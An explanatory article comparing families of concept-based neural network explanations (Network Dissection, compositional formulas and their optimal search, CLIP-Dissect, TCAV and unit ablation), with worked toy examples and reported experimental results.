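# Families of concept-based explanations of neural networks: how they differ, and whether they compete

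## What is a concept-based explanation, and along which lines do the methods differ?

A concept-based explanation describes what a neural network has learned, or why it gave a particular answer, in terms that people already use, such as "dog", "street" or "striped". Most of the work is on image-processing networks, though researchers also apply it to language models. Some families of methods attach words to individual units inside a trained network, others search for a concept in the joint activity of many units, and concept bottleneck models have the concepts built in from the start.

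Compositional explanations, one of the families that work on single units, match a unit to a logical formula such as ((Cat AND White) OR Dog). *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) extends this family and describes the others as complementary to it rather than competing with it. Whether that is right depends on what each family measures and what it needs to run.

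### A street photograph inside a network

Suppose a network that sorts photographs by scene (kitchen, coast, street) receives a picture of a red car waiting at a zebra crossing. The network processes the picture in layers, each computing new numbers from those the previous layer produced. In a convolutional network, the usual type in this research, a layer has up to several hundred neurons, also called units, filters or channels. Each neuron computes a value for every region of the picture, and the grid of these values is the neuron's activation map. Researchers say that a neuron fires where its value is high.

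Suppose one neuron fires on the white stripes of the crossing. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) found such a neuron in the fourth layer of a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. Their program labelled it "crosswalk", while a human annotator had written "horizontal lines". We can't tell from one street photograph which label is better, because the crossing and the lines are in the same place. Pictures of window blinds, or of a crossing with the paint worn off, would help because they show one without the other. So researchers run a large collection of images, called the probing dataset, through the trained network and record how each neuron responds. The probing dataset can differ from the data used to train the network.

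The researchers also need to know what the images show. For each picture, people (or lately another model) mark which pixels belong to a car, which to a tree and so on. This gives each concept a mask, a grid with a one wherever the concept lies and a zero everywhere else. Masks can overlap, so a pixel on a car's red door can belong to "door", "car" and "red" at once. Broden, the collection Bau and colleagues assembled, has labels for 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. Some of these labels, such as the scene label "street", cover the whole picture.

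Bau and colleagues also make a mask for a neuron. They enlarge its activation map to the size of the photograph and keep the positions where the value is among the neuron's highest 0.5 per cent over the whole dataset. One can then measure how much this mask overlaps the mask for "crossing".

For language models, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron as one intermediate dimension of a feed-forward layer. The neuron takes a value for each token, or piece of text, and there is no image to lay a mask over.

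### What counts as a concept

Nobody has settled this. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, still find that a principled definition is unclear. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the journal ACM Computing Surveys, quote a definition that admits "any abstraction, such as a colour, an object, or even an idea". They then distinguish four kinds that methods actually use. For the street photograph these could be:

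- the human-defined attribute "crossing"
- a cluster of stripy image patches that the network treats alike and that nobody has named yet
- a prototype, meaning a training photograph of a crossing (or a piece of one) that the network keeps for comparison
- a phrase from a written description of the class, such as "a road with painted stripes"

Definitions of a concept differ even for plain named attributes. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, take a concept to be the label that a person gives to a marked region. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, define it as a function that assigns every input a number between 0 and 1. Under the first definition, "crossing" comes with a patch of the photograph. Under the second, it is a single number for the whole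 photograph, say 0.9, which can indicate that the photograph contains a crossing but not where. Any information about position has to be stored in a separate object, which Kůr and colleagues call the concept's representation.

The result can also depend on whether a method looks for the neuron that best matches a concept or the concept that best matches a neuron. Zhang and colleagues, who treat concepts as sets of data points, show that these two searches can disagree. For example, the neuron that best detects crossings may have "horizontal lines" as its best label.

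### Why people stopped at pixels, and then didn't

Older explanation methods highlight pixels. For the street photograph, they produce a heat map that is brightest where the pixels contributed most to the answer "street". Poeta and colleagues collect criticisms of these methods. Gradient-based maps may stay the same after someone randomises the network's weights or the data labels, even though they are supposed to depend on what the network learned. Simple changes to the data can also make feature-importance scores misleading without changing the prediction.

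Better engineering might fix those faults, but not a more basic problem. A heat map shows which part of an image the network relies on, but not which features it detects there. A single bright patch can include white paint, stripes, asphalt and a pedestrian's shoes. A concept-based explanation is supposed to identify which of these affects the network's output.

Concept-based explanations can still be manipulated, although Poeta and colleagues present them as more stable under perturbation than pixel methods. In the same survey, they report attacks that alter a picture so that its class stays the same but its explanation changes. For example, "stripes" may no longer appear important for "zebra". They also concede that an explanation added after training cannot guarantee that the network uses the concept at all.

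Naming neurons is difficult because some are polysemantic, meaning they fire for several unrelated things, such as zebra crossings and piano keys. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) warn in *Toward Transparent AI* that interpretations of such neurons are more likely to be wrong or incomplete, and that attackers can exploit them. They called the cause of polysemanticity an open question. Feldhus and Kopf attribute it to superposition, in which the network represents a vast number of concepts as combinations of neuron activations, so any one neuron takes part in many of them.

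Two of the families handle this differently. Compositional explanations still label single neurons, but with longer labels such as "crossing OR piano". Sparse autoencoders are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers use them to look for cleaner units than single neurons in the layer as a whole.

### Five dimensions

In their open-vocabulary paper La Rosa and Gilpin name five dimensions on which the other families differ from compositional explanations. The list takes up half a sentence, with an example in brackets for each dimension and no definitions. Spelled out, it comes to roughly this:

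- *Goal* is the relation between network and concept that the method tries to establish. Alignment means that the neuron fires at the spot where the crossing is; correlation means that the neuron's value tends to be higher for photographs with a crossing somewhere in them.
- *Scope* is how much of the network one explanation covers. It may be a single band of one neuron's values, or an entire layer.
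- *Assumptions* are what the user must have before the method can run. One method needs a mask for every concept, another only a list of words.
- *Representation* is the form in which the result arrives. It may be a logical formula or a statistic.
- *Phase* is when the concepts come in. A post-hoc method analyses a network that has finished training, while an ante-hoc model makes its predictions through the concepts.

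Two of the bracketed examples need explaining. For scope, La Rosa and Gilpin contrast "neuron clusters" with layers. They probably mean parts of one neuron's activity, not groups of neurons, because elsewhere in the paper a cluster is a group of one neuron's activation values. For assumptions, they name two requirements, access to the network's internals and the availability of masks, which are not opposites.

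The dimensions are also not fully independent. To measure whether a neuron fires where the crossing is, you have to know where the crossing is, so a user whose goal is alignment needs masks, or a model that can produce them.

### How earlier surveys sorted the field

Poeta and colleagues start from the user's situation. They ask whether the user can modify the model and whether the user has annotated concepts. After at most one further question, which depends on those answers, the user arrives at one of nine categories. Kůr and colleagues reduce the scheme to how concepts enter the model, how people obtain them and what the explanation describes. An explanation can link a concept to an output class ("a beak, therefore a parrot"), link a concept to a neuron, or visualise the concept.

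This is the most practical of the schemes, and it treats the families as options for a user to choose from. It distinguishes much less finely between the explanations the methods produce. In the survey's table of post-hoc methods, Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with one word, has the same codes for concept type, explanation type and explanation scope as compositional explanations, which label each neuron with a formula. The table also has no entry for sparse autoencoders, because the review covers papers only up to July 2023.

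*From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) groups methods mainly by whether they study neurons or layers. It divides the neuron methods into those that compare a concept with the neuron's activations and those that intervene, by changing the input or the neuron and recording the effect. The layer methods are concept vectors (directions in a layer's activation space), probing classifiers and concept bottleneck models.

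Lee and colleagues' division between neurons and layers is nominally about scope, but it also seems to depend on phase. They say that each concept in a bottleneck model has its own neuron, yet they put the model under layers, seemingly because they reserve the neuron category for post-hoc explanations of trained networks.

Their comparison category also includes both Network Dissection, which compares masks, and CLIP-Dissect, which uses a model of images and text to compare whole images with words. Lee and colleagues treat CLIP-Dissect as a way to avoid Network Dissection's need for labelled images, but La Rosa and Gilpin, in their companion paper, assign it to a different family. The number of families, and which methods belong together, depend a good deal on who classifies them.

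Räuker and colleagues review over 300 works and sort them first by the part of the network that a method explains (weights, neurons, subnetworks or internal representations), then by whether the method acts during or after training. They argue that engineers care more about how a technique operates on a network than about when it is applied. They leave out methods that attribute an answer to input pixels, and they admit that their scheme sometimes separates related work.

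Räuker and colleagues also point out connections between methods that fall under different subheadings. For example, they call concept vectors a post-hoc solution to the same problem that disentanglement addresses by training a network so that each neuron tends to stand for one concept. The two therefore seem to compete, at least for someone who is free to retrain the network.

Set against La Rosa and Gilpin's five dimensions, the three schemes look like this:

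| Does the scheme sort by... | Poeta and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Räuker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Partly: link to a class or to a neuron | For neurons only: comparison or intervention | Partly: perturbing neurons has its own heading |
| Scope | Partly: one prediction or the whole model | Yes: neuron or layer | Yes: weights, neurons, subnetworks, representations |
| Assumptions | Yes: modifiable model, annotated concepts | No | No |
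| Representation | No | No | No |
| Phase | Yes | Only under layers | Yes |

None of the surveys sorts the methods by representation, although the logical formula distinguishes compositional explanations from Network Dissection. None of them separates alignment from correlation either, and La Rosa and Gilpin base their case for treating the families as complementary mainly on that difference.

Their own list also leaves something out, namely whether the crossing had anything to do with the answer "street". Alignment and correlation both tie a concept to activity inside the network, and so does the example they give for goal. Poeta and colleagues cover the connection to the answer with their link between concept and class, and Lee and colleagues cover it with experiments in which someone changes a neuron and watches the output.

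## How does a compositional explanation describe a neuron?

Compositional explanations extend Network Dissection, the method that produced the "crosswalk" label. Both methods prepare the data and score labels in the same way, but a compositional explanation can combine several concepts, while Network Dissection considers only single ones. There are so many possible combinations that finding the best one becomes the hard part.

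### Labelling a neuron with one concept

Bau and colleagues treat each neuron as a way of marking out one concept in pictures and measure, without further training, how well it does so. They start with a mask of the positions where the neuron's values are in its highest 0.5 per cent. Because an activation map is much coarser than a picture, the program enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the missing values by blending the nearest known ones. The program then compares the neuron's mask with the mask of every concept and labels the neuron with the concept that scores highest.

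The score is intersection over union, or IoU. Writing N for the positions where the neuron fires and C for the positions where the concept lies, it is

IoU = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

where the bars mean "number of positions in". The counts run over the whole dataset, so each neuron gets one score per concept and not one per picture. An IoU of 1 means that the two masks coincide, and 0 means that they never touch.

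A toy dataset with only six locations, which comes from La Rosa and Gilpin, makes this easy to check by hand:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Concept A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Concept B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Concept C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |

All three concepts overlap the neuron at two locations. B covers only one location where the neuron doesn't fire, while A and C cover two each, so B has the smallest union and the best score. Network Dissection would label this neuron "B".

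Scores on real data are far lower. Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept when the IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the neuron's mask is so small that high scores are almost impossible for large concepts. If sky covers 10 per cent of a dataset and the neuron's mask covers about 0.5 per cent, even a neuron that fires only on sky can reach an IoU of only about 0.05. The threshold is a convention, and Bau and colleagues report that moving it changes the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks rank.

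Bau and colleagues also had paid raters check the labels, using only neurons whose meaning people could agree on. The raters saw 15 pictures with the most strongly activating patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, 71 per cent of the program's labels passed, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, 37 per cent of the program's labels and 82 per cent of the human labels passed. Bau and colleagues attribute the first-layer gap to the concept list, which has too few words for simple patterns. A neuron that detects something missing from the list gets a poor score even if its behaviour is clear.

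### From a concept to a formula

Some neurons pass the cut-off for several concepts at once, but Network Dissection keeps only the top one. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) instead lets the label be a logical formula. This requires little change to the method, because one can compute a formula's mask from the masks of its concepts, position by position. The mask for "water OR river" has a one wherever either concept's mask has a one. AND requires a one in both masks, and "water AND NOT blue" keeps the water that isn't blue. The IoU is then calculated as before, and a formula of length one is a Network Dissection label.

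There are too many possible formulas to score them all. La Rosa and Gilpin's counting rule gives about 15 billion for the 1,198 Broden concepts they use, with three operators and at most three concepts per formula. Mu and Andreas therefore use beam search. They score each concept on its own and keep the best ten, extend each of those with every operator and concept, keep the best ten of the results, and repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length.

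To see what this can miss, take the six locations again and keep only the best candidate at each step:

- Step one keeps B, with 2/4.
- Step two extends B. "B AND A" is true at locations 1 and 2 only, so its mask is 110000 and its IoU is 2/3. The runner-up, "B OR C", is true everywhere and scores 3/6.
- Step three adds C to "B AND A". The best result is "(B AND A) OR C", with 3/5, which is worse than 2/3. The search ends with (B AND A).

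But ((C AND NOT A) OR B) scores 3/4. "C AND NOT A" is true only at location 3, the one firing location that B misses. Adding B gives the mask 111100, which covers all three firing locations and one where the neuron doesn't fire.

The search misses this formula because its first half, "C AND NOT A", scores only 1/3 by itself, less than C alone. Keeping three candidates per step wouldn't help, since three other two-concept formulas score higher (2/3, 3/5 and 1/2). Keeping ten would help, but only because the toy example has twelve formulas of that length, while Broden has millions.

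### What the formulas showed in a scene classifier

Mu and Andreas applied the method to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes, using 1,105 concepts. Network Dissection had labelled neuron 106 "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with a formula of up to three concepts, and to 0.17 with ten. The longest formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields, and excludes football fields. So the neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was a misleading label.

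They then read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 69 per cent of these neurons had learned some meaningful combination and that 31 per cent were polysemantic. The 88 meaningful ones fell into three groups:

- For 50 neurons the words in the formula obviously belong together, as with different kinds of tower.
- For 28 the words look unrelated but the pictures share a visual pattern. One formula is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the neuron appears to detect vertical rails, which Broden has no label for.
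- For 10 the formula narrows a concept down, as in "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

Neurons in the second group are easy to misread from the formula alone. "Cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, and a reader has to look at the pictures to notice the rails they share. The 69 and 31 per cent therefore depend on human judgement as well as the formulas.

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to fool the network. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the answer "swimming hole". When they coloured the water in a picture blue, the answer changed to "grotto", both in this network and in several others. Another neuron, which contributes to "clean room", also fires for igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". This failed on the other networks. These examples are suggestive,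 but Mu and Andreas picked the cases by hand, and they warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

### The same method on sentences

Mu and Andreas's second test case was natural language inference. The model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. They studied 1,024 neurons near the output, using 10,000 sentence pairs. Most of the concepts were about the words in one sentence, such as "the hypothesis contains the word *nobody*" or "the premise contains a plural noun", and a few were about how many words the two sentences share. A neuron counted as firing whenever its value was above zero.

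Here each neuron has one value for a whole sentence pair, so sentence pairs take the place of pixels. The IoU measures how closely the pairs picked out by the neuron match those picked out by the formula, but the IoU can't locate anything within a sentence. La Rosa and Gilpin define compositional explanations by their spatial alignment, which doesn't fit the sentence-pair half of the paper that introduced these explanations.

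The formulas revealed many shortcuts. Neuron 39 fires when the hypothesis contains "nobody", with a few exceptions that depend on the premise, and pushes the model towards "contradiction". Given a premise about three women preparing a meal, the model correctly predicted "entailment" for the hypothesis that the ladies are cooking. When Mu and Andreas changed the hypothesis to say that nobody but the ladies is cooking, the model predicted "contradiction", although the premise neither implies nor contradicts the new hypothesis.

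Scores in this experiment need more careful interpretation than those for images. The formula for neuron 473 has an IoU of 0.586, higher than the 0.465 for "nobody", yet Mu and Andreas mark the neuron as unclear. The formula requires that the premise contain a noun and the hypothesis contain none of three words, which is true of a large share of ordinary sentence pairs. A neuron that fires on most inputs can get a high but uninformative IoU from a formula that holds for most inputs.

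### Longer formulas nearly always score higher

In the scene classifier, the mean IoU rose 68 per cent, from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, and then levelled off. In the language model, it was still rising past a formula length of 30. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, found a similar effect with three concepts, with the mean rising from 0.05 to 0.08.

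Some of this increase is real, as the bullring shows. But raising the maximum length can never lower the best possible score, because the shorter formulas are still allowed. The search can keep adding "OR" and a concept that happens to cover a few leftover positions. La Rosa and colleagues warn that length can raise IoU artificially. Most later work stops at three concepts, mainly to keep the formulas readable.

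Mu and Andreas offer another argument for longer formulas. With single concepts, only 42 per cent of the labels belong to just one neuron, and "pool table" alone is assigned to 15 neurons. With formulas of length three, 97 per cent of the labels are unique, which they read as evidence that the neurons are specialised. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because even two neurons that behave almost alike would rarely get the same formula when there are billions to choose from.

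*Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) proposes a different score, detection accuracy, which is the share of the formula's mask on which the neuron fires. It can also be used to determine when the search should stop, so nobody has to fix a length in advance. In the toy example, detection accuracy reverses the ranking. "B AND A" gets 2/2, because the neuron fires wherever the formula is true, while the formula with the best IoU gets 3/4. Detection accuracy ignores location 3, where the neuron fires and "B AND A" is false, so someone who wants to know what else activates the neuron would prefer IoU.

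### Does a high score mean a good neuron?

Mu and Andreas measured the network's accuracy on the inputs where a given neuron fires and compared it with the neuron's IoU. For the scene classifier, the correlation was positive (r = 0.31), so the network tended to be more accurate when an easily described neuron was active. For the language model, the correlation was negative and stronger (r = −0.60).

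They argue that the result depends on the concepts. Objects and colours are sensible evidence about a scene, but the presence of a single word is usually poor evidence about whether one sentence implies another. A language neuron that a few words describe well is therefore probably a shortcut. This seems right, though neither correlation shows that the neurons cause the accuracy. For example, a neuron for pool tables is active mostly on pictures of poolrooms, which may be easy to classify regardless of what that neuron does.

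### Finding the best formula for certain

For years, nobody knew how often beam search missed the best formula on real networks. La Rosa and Gilpin worked this out in their paper on guaranteed optimal explanations (November 2025, revised May 2026) by building a search that always finds the best formula.

Testing every possible formula would take too long to be practical. One estimate for a brute-force search is about 400 million hours, assuming 0.005 seconds per formula. That looks much too high, because 15 billion formulas at that rate would take about 21,000 hours, or nearly two and a half years, per neuron. The larger figure seems to count 0.005 seconds for every elementary comparison of mask values instead of for every formula.

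Their method rests on the fact that one can often work out a formula's score, or at least limits on it, by adding and subtracting a few counts without comparing any masks. They first rewrite the IoU as

IoU = overlap / (size of the neuron's mask + extras)

where the extras are locations at which the formula is true but the neuron doesn't fire. Then they split both the overlap and the extras into locations that carry exactly one concept and locations that carry several.

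Locations with only one concept are easy to count exactly. In the toy example, these are location 3, which has only C, and location 4, which has only B. Joining two concepts with OR keeps all such locations from both. AND removes them all, since the other concept is absent there, and AND NOT keeps those of the concept on its left.

Where several concepts share a location, the counts give only bounds. Suppose a neuron fires at ten shared locations in a photograph, of which "white" covers six and "crossing" covers seven. Then "white AND crossing" overlaps the neuron at no fewer than three of these locations, because 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, and at no more than six, because "white" covers only six. The range is seven to ten for "white OR crossing" and zero to three for "white AND NOT crossing". The extras have bounds of the same kind.

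For a formula below the maximum length, La Rosa and Gilpin also estimate the best score that any extension could reach. If the extension uses OR, for instance, they add the largest overlaps that other concepts could contribute, capped at the number of locations where the neuron fires, and assume that the new concepts bring no new extras. The estimate is usually far too high, but never too low.

The search itself is a best-first search:

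1. Put the single concepts in a queue, ordered by the highest score that each could still lead to.
2. Take the first entry. If the program has estimated it only from totals over the whole dataset, compute tighter bounds picture by picture and put it back.
3. If the entry can still grow, extend it with every concept and operator, estimate the results and add them to the queue. If it is final, compare the masks and compute its true IoU.
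4. Delete every entry whose upper bound lies below the best lower bound found so far, and repeat until the queue is empty.

Step 4 never deletes an entry that could lead to the highest-scoring formula, because the upper bounds are never too low. In the toy example, beam search drops "C AND NOT A" because it scores only 1/3, but best-first search keeps it because adding B could still raise its score to 3/4.

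"Optimal" here means optimal among the formulas the search allows. Each concept may appear only once, and the formula has to grow by one concept at a time, which rules out "(cat AND white) OR (dog AND black)", for example. A formula must also never be true where none of its concepts is present, so NOT appears only after AND. Earlier work mostly made the same assumptions without stating them.

The run times below are averages per neuron for ResNet-18, with formulas of up to three concepts, on one graphics card:

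| Probing data | Concepts | Plain beam search | Beam search guided by the bounds | Optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25, no overlaps | 2.8 s | 0.17 s | 0.08 s |
| ADE20K (extended) | 847, no overlaps | 450 s | 12 s | 91 s |
| Broden | 1,198, many overlaps | 5,929 s | 123 s | 5,768 s |

When concepts don't overlap, the optimal search is quick, because joining two concepts with AND gives an empty mask, AND NOT leaves the first concept unchanged, and the bounds become exact. On Broden, the search estimates scores for about 128 million formulas per neuron but compares masks for only 47 of them on average. It takes about as long as plain beam search, roughly an hour and a half per neuron, and somewhat longer for AlexNet and DenseNet. For all 512 neurons of the ResNet layer, that adds up to about five weeks on one GPU.

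Plain beam search is no longer the obvious alternative to the optimal search, though, because La Rosa and colleagues had already cut its running time from about an hour to under two minutes per neuron. Their method uses the concepts' bounding boxes to skip formulas that have no chance of being selected. It guarantees the best formula inside the beam, but not the best overall. The optimal search also slows down when almost every location has several concepts, and La Rosa and Gilpin give Mu and Andreas's sentence pairs as an example.

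### How much had beam search missed?

La Rosa and Gilpin found that beam search on Broden, keeping five candidates per step, returned a formula other than the optimal one for 9 per cent of the neurons in ResNet, 23 per cent in AlexNet and 39 per cent in DenseNet. In a small share of these cases, the two formulas have the same score and differ only in how they connect the concepts. Mu and Andreas had kept ten candidates per step, which presumably misses the optimal formula less often.

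The gains in IoU are tiny:

| Network | Not optimal | Mean IoU, beam search | Mean IoU, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The means cover only the neurons for which the two searches disagree. Over the whole ResNet layer, the average would change by less than 0.001. Beam search fails most often on DenseNet, where scores are right at the 0.04 cut-off. La Rosa and Gilpin see little point in insisting on optimality below that cut-off.

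The optimal formula can differ greatly in wording from the one beam search finds, even when their scores are close. For ResNet's neuron 56, beam search found "(table AND dining room) OR lamp", which scores 0.045, while the optimal formula, "(table OR chair) AND dining room", scores 0.051. The difference is more worrying for AlexNet's neuron 21. Beam search found a formula about streets, "(road AND street) AND NOT white", which scores 0.028, while the optimal formula is about indoor floors, "(waiting room OR home poolroom) AND floor", and scores 0.031.

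A difference of 0.003 is little reason to conclude that this neuron is about floors. Both formulas leave most of its activity unexplained, and a slightly different set of pictures might reverse their order. An optimal search removes search errors, but the best formula it finds can still be a weak match. La Rosa and Gilpin suggest returning every formula within a set distance of the best score, which would expose such near-ties, though the user would have to read several formulas for each neuron.

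## Does the method find where a concept is, what varies with it, or what it does to the output?

IoU measures only the spatial alignment between a neuron's activations and a concept, so even a perfect IoU would not show whether the network uses the neuron. One can instead measure the statistical association between a neuron's values and the presence of a concept, or influence, which is how much the network's answer depends on the neuron or the concept.

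### A neuron that fires next to boats

Suppose a probing dataset has four photographs, each divided into a left and a right half. Two have water on the left and a boat on the right, and the neuron fires only on the water. The other two show a street with no boat or water, and the neuron doesn't fire.

| (left half, right half) | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
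| Boat | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Water | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Over whole photographs, the neuron and the boat have the same pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), so their correlation is 1. But they never occur in the same half, so the overlap is zero halves, the union is four, and the IoU is 0/4 = 0. The neuron's correlation with water is also 1, but their IoU is 2/2 = 1.

Correlation can't separate "boat" from "water" in this dataset, so someone who relied on it might mistake the neuron for a boat detector. But correlation does show, unlike the IoU of 0, that the neuron's value perfectly predicts which photographs contain a boat.

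An IoU of 0 doesn't rule out that the boat causes the neuron to fire. A neuron deep in a convolutional network receives input from a large part of the picture, so the boat on the right could make it fire on the left. One could test this by erasing the boat and running the photograph through the network again. *LINE* (2026) describes a similar check for vision networks, in which an image-editing model removes only the object named in a neuron's label and the researchers compare the neuron's activation before and after. This causal test examines what drives the neuron, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the network's answer.

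### How CLIP-Dissect chooses a word

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, label neurons by association. They use CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions to give a picture and a fitting text similar vectors. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every picture in the probing dataset against every word in a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words. The score is the inner product of CLIP's vector for the picture and its vector for the word.
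2. Run the same pictures through the network under study, and reduce the neuron's activation map for each picture to one number, the mean.
3. Compare the neuron's numbers with the scores of each word over the same pictures, and choose the word that matches best.

Step two discards location, because a neuron that fires on the left has the same mean as one that fires equally strongly on the right. Oikarinen and Weng call this the main limitation of their method compared with earlier work.

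The result depends heavily on how step three measures the best match. Oikarinen and Weng tested several measures on the last layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for a known class. With 1,000 class names to choose from, they identified the correct name for only 15.9 per cent of the neurons using cosine similarity, but for 95.0 per cent using a measure they call SoftWPMI.

SoftWPMI first computes how well a word fits a neuron:

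fit = product over pictures of [1 + q(p − 1)]

Here p is the probability that CLIP assigns to the word for a given picture, and q is the assumed probability that the picture is an example of what the neuron detects. The value of q is 0.998 for the picture that activates the neuron most, falls to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is 0 for all others. If CLIP gives the word a probability of only 0.01, the top picture multiplies the fit by about 0.012, the hundredth by about 0.040, and each picture after that by 1, which changes nothing. With the paper's settings, the final score is the logarithm of the ratio of this fit to the word's average fit to all neurons in the layer. A vague word that suits every neuron therefore scores low.

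So "correlation", La Rosa and Gilpin's word for this goal, is loose. If two neurons in a layer had the same top hundred pictures in the same order, they would get the same label, however differently they behaved on the rest of the dataset.

CLIP-Dissect can also label a neuron correctly when none of the pictures show the concept. Oikarinen and Weng labelled ResNet-50's last layer using CIFAR-100, which they say has no birds or dogs. The method still found the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons and the right breed for 46 of 118 dog neurons. Two heron neurons got their labels from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. No alignment method could do this, because a concept that is absent from the dataset has an IoU of 0 with every neuron.

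The method makes the mistakes we would expect from the boat example. In the first layer of ResNet-152, it labeled one neuron "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue. One unit in a scene-recognition ResNet-18 appears to be labeled "kayaking" by CLIP-Dissect and "water" by Network Dissection. Both labels could be right, since the photographs that activate the unit may show kayaking while the unit responds to the water.

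### How TCAV tests a concept against an answer

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, don't label neurons. They start with a concept and an answer, such as "striped" and "zebra", and estimate whether the concept pushes the network towards the answer. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Collect photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
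2. Run both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The classifier's boundary is a flat surface in the layer's activation space. The direction perpendicular to it (its normal), pointing to the striped side, is the concept vector *v*.
3. For each photograph of a zebra, compute how fast the network's raw score for "zebra" changes as the activations move along *v*. This is the directional derivative S = ∇h · *v*, where h is the class score as a function of the layer's activations.
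4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive.
5. Repeat the training with different random photographs, typically 500 times, and accept the concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. If the gradient for another is (−1, 0.5), then S = −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2, so the same step lowers the score. If S is positive for three out of four photographs, the TCAV score is 0.75.

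Step five is needed because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a vector. For example, "dotted" got a high score for "zebra" in one layer, but the significance test rejected it.

Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV where they could find out what the network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were often wrong for some networks and always right for one. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions. Accuracy should stay high only if a network had learned from the picture itself. All four networks had relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but their reliance on it varied for cucumbers. The TCAV scores closely matched this pattern, which is good evidence for the method, although the dataset was small and artificial.

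One weakness of TCAV is that its score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a concept that raises the zebra score by a negligible amount in every photograph gets the maximum score of 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivative instead.

The concept vector also comes from association. The classifier in step two can use anything that distinguishes the two sets of photographs, including things that accompany the concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector learned from photographs of CEOs, pictures of pinstripes ranked highest. In the boat example, a classifier could separate boat photographs from street photographs using the water neuron alone. TCAV might then show boats influencing the answer "harbour" when the influence actually comes from water.

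### Why a good label doesn't show that a neuron matters

Suppose someone zeroes all the weights that carry the water neuron's output to later layers. The neuron still fires on the same pixels, so its IoU, correlation with boats and CLIP-Dissect label don't change. But the network's answer no longer depends on the neuron. Alignment and association use only the neuron's own values, which come from the input and earlier layers, while influence depends on the layers after the neuron.

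Changing the picture doesn't show what one neuron contributes to the answer either. When Mu and Andreas changed a network's answer by colouring the water blue, every neuron in the network received the altered picture. To isolate one neuron's contribution, researchers have to change only that neuron.

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, did this with VGG-16, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They switched off units in its last convolutional layer by setting their output to zero, without retraining the network, and measured how well it could distinguish one kind of scene from all the others. For "ski resort", the four most important of the 512 units match snow, mountains, houses and trees.

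| Units switched off | Accuracy for "ski resort" (chance 50%) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The results are similar for the other classes. On average, switching off a class's 20 most important units lowers its accuracy to 53.0 per cent, while switching off the other 492 instead lowers it by only 3.6 percentage points.

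This shows that some units with sensible labels matter to the output. It doesn't show that a good label predicts importance, because the researchers ranked the units by the damage done when each was removed and looked at the labels afterwards. They did find that units important to many classes tend to have higher IoU, so alignment carries some information about influence. But a unit has the same IoU score for every answer, while its influence depends on the answer being considered. The 492 units that can be removed with little effect on recognizing "ski resort" are essential for the other scenes.

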